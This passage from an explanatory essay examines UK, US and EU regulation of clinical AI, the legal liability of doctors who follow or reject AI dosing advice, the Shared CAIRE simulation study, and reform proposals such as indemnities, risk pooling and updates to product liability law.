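There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. Habli and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Good evidence would be hard to get, because major accidents are rare and regulators do not assign safety cases at random. Safety cases can also become a paper exercise, a danger raised in the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force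 Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. Asking developers to update a safety case regularly could simply produce more paperwork if nobody acts on it.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

England already asks manufacturers of health IT systems for a safety case. Under the standard DCB0129, they must manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. To show that they meet the standard, they supply a safety case report and a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. Another standard, DCB0160, covers the hospitals and other care organisations that use the systems.

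The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. Focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply, although recent legislation allows for stricter duties in future versions. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England does not appear to have published revised standards by December.

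The standards therefore partly support continuing assurance, but they leave manufacturers and hospitals to judge which risks are acceptable. They set no common limit on how much control may be lost.

Britain may soon go further. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission on AI in health care in 2025. In September 2026 the commission recommended replacing a single approval with continuous monitoring, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also recommended that new models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely. This would be a practical way to limit uncertainty, because the least proven systems would face the tightest restrictions. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*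 (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, but accepting them does not itself change the rules.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. A plan for the AI Clinician might permit retraining on new records every year if the new version made no more hazardous recommendations than the old one.

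This supplies a test that people agree on before the change, which the 2020 proposals lacked. But the plans are optional, and they cover changes to the software, so they would not help much if the software stayed the same and doctors stopped checking it. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, see the plans as a move towards continuous assessment, but still count surveillance after a device reaches the market among the main gaps in American regulation.

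The European Union's AI Act has the broadest monitoring duties of the three. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor how they operate. Software that recommends drug doses would probably count as high-risk. But the Act's original timetable applied these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, so they do not yet bind a manufacturer of such software.

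Article 14 also requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. This addresses the loss of control but does not set a limit on how much loss is acceptable. The monitoring duty in Article 72 covers, where relevant, a system's interaction with other AI systems, but it does not expressly include how doctors change their habits around it. A manufacturer might meet this duty with years of performance data without knowing whether anyone was checking the doses.

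## Simulated consultations and the doctor's legal liability

Habli, Lawton and Porter set the law aside in 2020 but returned to it four years later with seven other researchers, including Phillip Morgan of York Law School. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that English law could leave doctors liable for errors they had little power to prevent. A liability sink is a person who draws legal liability away from the people who designed, sold and installed a system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer component.

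NHS guidance requires a health professional to take the final decision, so a clinician is always closely involved when a patient is harmed. Companies also have a reason to keep a clinician involved, because software that supports a clinician is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than software that makes the diagnosis. Lawton and his co-authors compare the doctor to the driver of a Tesla. In many collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. They think the driver would probably still be liable in Britain, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

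### Why a patient would sue the doctor

Suppose a doctor in Leeds follows the AI Clinician's recommendation and gives a patient far too much fluid. The patient survives with damaged lungs and wants compensation.

The simplest claim is for negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent doctor and that this probably caused the injury. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). So the patient's lawyers mainly need the medical notes and an intensive care specialist who will say that no responsible colleague would have given so much fluid.

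Alternatively, the patient could use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. That sounds easier, but Lawton and colleagues describe several obstacles:

- Software that arrives without hardware does not appear to count as a product. The Act covers a faulty infusion pump, but probably not a dosing program that the hospital downloaded.
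- The court asks whether the product was defective when the producer supplied it. It would not help the patient to show that the software had gone out of date on the ward.
- The patient has to identify the defect and prove that it caused the injury, which takes expensive experts when the software is opaque.
- The producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

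The patient could also sue the company for negligence, or the hospital for failing to train its staff. Both claims need more evidence than the one against the doctor.

The doctor's employer usually pays the damages, under a rule called vicarious liability. This gives the patient a defendant with money, but the court must first find that the doctor was negligent. Being found at fault can still be serious for the doctor, because clinicians involved in errors sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Learning from a mistake can help them cope, but they can't learn much from an error that nobody can explain.

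The doctor or the hospital could try to recover some of the money from the software company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. They would first have to show that the company was also liable for the injury, which raises the same obstacles. The company's contract may also rule out such claims.

### Would the doctor lose?

Lawton and his co-authors explain convincingly why the doctor is the easiest person to sue, but that does not mean the doctor is likely to lose. A bad outcome is not enough to prove negligence. Doctors disagree so much about fluids in sepsis that responsible specialists would defend a wide range of doses. If the Leeds doctor's dose fell within that range, the negligence claim would fail, and the patient would be left with a product claim that would probably fail too. If both claims failed, the doctor would not be a liability sink, because nobody would be liable,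 and the patient would get no compensation.

A doctor who rejects good advice may also face less legal risk than it seems. Berz argues that doctors do not breach their duty merely by declining to defer to a system that outperforms them on average. In Berz's view, they have a duty to follow the system only if an institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice. Berz also argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep or disclose records within its control, so a company or hospital could not defend itself simply by saying that its system is opaque. These are a scholar's arguments, and a court might not accept them.

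In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), *Bolam* still applies to clinical negligence, and NHS trusts that use AI have a "non-delegable" duty of care, so a trust remains answerable for care it hands over to someone else. Patients may therefore have a claim against the hospital that does not depend on blaming one doctor.

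Developers may also be liable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a program that reads scans, whose developer may owe patients a duty of care if the developer knew, or should have known, that the program was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The false blood result that silently changes a sepsis dose is a similar problem. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input. An assistive system such as the AI Clinician therefore leaves the doctor more exposed to liability than an autonomous one would.

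### The Shared CAIRE study

Much of the group's evidence about doctors comes from simulated consultations. The White Paper *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and ten others, 2025) reports the results of the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project. The MPS Foundation, which is linked to the Medical Protection Society, funded the project. The society supports doctors facing claims, so it has an interest in moving liability towards software companies.

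Twenty-one doctors each held three consultations with actors playing patients. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the AI's output in advance, rather than using a working system, and displayed it in a mock patient record. In each specialty, the AI agreed with clinical guidance in one case, contradicted it in another and oversimplified a third, in which the right decision was unclear.

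The researchers also varied how the AI took part, giving each doctor three of these six models:

| Model | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing |
| 2. Recommendation | Recommended a treatment, which the doctor accepted or replaced |
| 3. Information | Highlighted relevant facts and risks without recommending a treatment |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Did both |
| 5. AI agrees a decision with the patient | Talked to the patient and agreed a treatment, which the doctor approved or rejected |
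| 6. AI talks to the patient first | Talked to the patient, then gave the doctor the conversation and a recommendation before the doctor saw the patient |

The doctors generally preferred the third model. They liked having risk figures, and some showed them to patients. Several were uncomfortable with bare recommendations. In one case the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier premature birth made this unsafe. The obstetrician disagreed but wondered, "am I barking up the wrong tree?" A diabetes doctor felt some pressure to start insulin when they would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes.

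Lawton and colleagues call this "algorithmic deference", meaning that a doctor follows the AI even when its advice seems second-best. They worry particularly that doctors will do this to protect themselves from liability. However, the White Paper does not report how often doctors deferred to the AI, or which model led to the best decisions. It is better evidence of how doctors feel about AI advice than of how the advice affects patients.

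Every doctor said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. In the fifth model, where they could have approved the AI's decision without a consultation, they all chose to see the patient.

### What the actors and reviewers said

In 41 of 53 simulations (77%), the actors said the doctor had not told them about the AI. Most did not mind, though a few wondered what else the doctor had left out.

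The 77% is hard to interpret because the 53 simulations seem to include some in which there was no AI to mention. The White Paper also gives "disclosure" figures of 28 out of 35 for diabetes and 13 out of 18 for obstetrics. These add up to the 41 patients who were not told, so they must be the figures for non-disclosure. This means the obstetricians told their patients more often than the diabetes doctors did.

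The researchers then sent transcripts to other clinicians, who stood in for the responsible body of opinion in *Bolam*. The paper reports 28 reviewers in its method section but 27 in its results. The reviewers mostly agreed with the outcomes. When asked who would be responsible if the patient came to harm, they named the clinician in 30 of 67 answers. Another 18 answers fell under "other", including four that named the hospital trust.

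The reported categories for this question were the clinician, the patient, both, no one and "other". The actors' answers covered the clinician, the patient and the AI. Neither set includes the company that made the software, so the results cannot show how people would divide responsibility between a doctor and a developer, which is the subject of the liability sink argument. The results also measure opinions about responsibility, which do not bind courts.

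The sample was small, and the doctors talked to actors who faced no real operation or lifelong treatment. No doctor tried more than half of the models, so the preference for information is little more than a useful hint for designers.

### Should AI stop recommending treatments?

The first two of the White Paper's seven recommendations are that AI tools should, for now, give doctors information but not recommendations, and that product liability law should be revised before hospitals deploy systems that recommend treatments. Lawton and colleagues argue that a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI tool is easier to sue than the company that made it, and that a doctor who rejects the advice will have to explain why in court if the patient is harmed. They want doctors to remain liable but companies to share the liability.

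Under this policy, a hospital could not use the AI Clinician to propose a dose. The system might instead show the predicted outcome of each of several doses and leave the doctor to choose.

This would not close the legal gap. A false risk figure can mislead a doctor as badly as a false recommendation, and the 1987 Act applies no better to software that supplies information. The group accepted in 2024 that giving information may not remove a doctor's liability, but argued that doctors should feel more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understand and control.

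Even that benefit is uncertain, because information can also push a doctor towards a decision. An obstetrician who sees a high risk of uterine rupture is likely to lean towards a caesarean section even if the AI doesn't recommend one. One doctor who found it "unpleasant" to disagree with the AI was using the information model, according to the White Paper's label. Another described acting as "a vessel" for the AI's facts in two consultations, one of which also used the information model.

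Less directive advice may not lead to better decisions, since the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment did better with a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. This does not refute the White Paper, because neither study compared a recommendation with the information behind it and measured which led to better treatment.

No trial has shown that a system like the AI Clinician benefits patients, so withholding its recommendations does little harm. If a trial showed that a system's recommendations saved lives, withholding them until Parliament amended a statute would be hard to justify.

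### Other ways to share the cost

The White Paper allows an exception. Hospitals could buy a system that makes recommendations if the company agreed to provide an indemnity or share losses. If a court then found the Leeds doctor liable for following the AI Clinician's advice, the company would cover some or all of the damages. Such an agreement needs no new law and gives the company a reason to prevent errors. But the court would still have found the doctor negligent, and the proposed indemnity does not cover a doctor who wrongly rejects the advice.

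Hospitals may also struggle to get such terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

Risk pooling would depend less on each hospital's bargaining power. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) expect courts to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects, and call for law reform that considers pooling alongside detailed professional guidance. Lawton and his co-authors describe a version in which clinicians and software companies would join an insurance scheme that covers harm from AI. If the Leeds patient were owed £500,000, the scheme would pay it without a separate lawsuit over the software's share of the blame. Premiums would need careful design because a flat rate would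 make careful developers subsidise careless ones, and a new system has no claims record to base a price on.

Neither remedy clearly helps a patient who cannot prove that anyone was negligent. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without proof of fault. Such compensation would help the Leeds patient even if the doctor's dose was defensible, and would not require a finding against the doctor.

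The European Union has reformed product liability instead. Its new directive extends the definition of a product to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. The directive will apply only to products placed on the market after that date, so older systems stay under the old rules, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. Because of Brexit, the directive does not change the law for the hospital in Leeds.

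Britain is at an earlier stage. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". The commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals, set out on its *Product liability* page, would count software and AI as products, including when customers download them. When evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a court could presume the product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise. The existing defences would remain, with updates for digital products.

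These changes would remove some obstacles to suing the company. Patients could still choose to sue the doctor, but a hospital that had paid damages could more easily recover a share from the company, because the company would more often be liable too.

The MHRA's commission on AI in health care also recognised the risk of clinicians becoming liability sinks. But it made no specific recommendation on product liability law, which disappointed Medical Protection, the Medical Protection Society's arm for doctors. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Hospitals that followed the White Paper would probably have to wait until at least 2028 to use AI that recommends treatments, unless the company agreed to share the losses.
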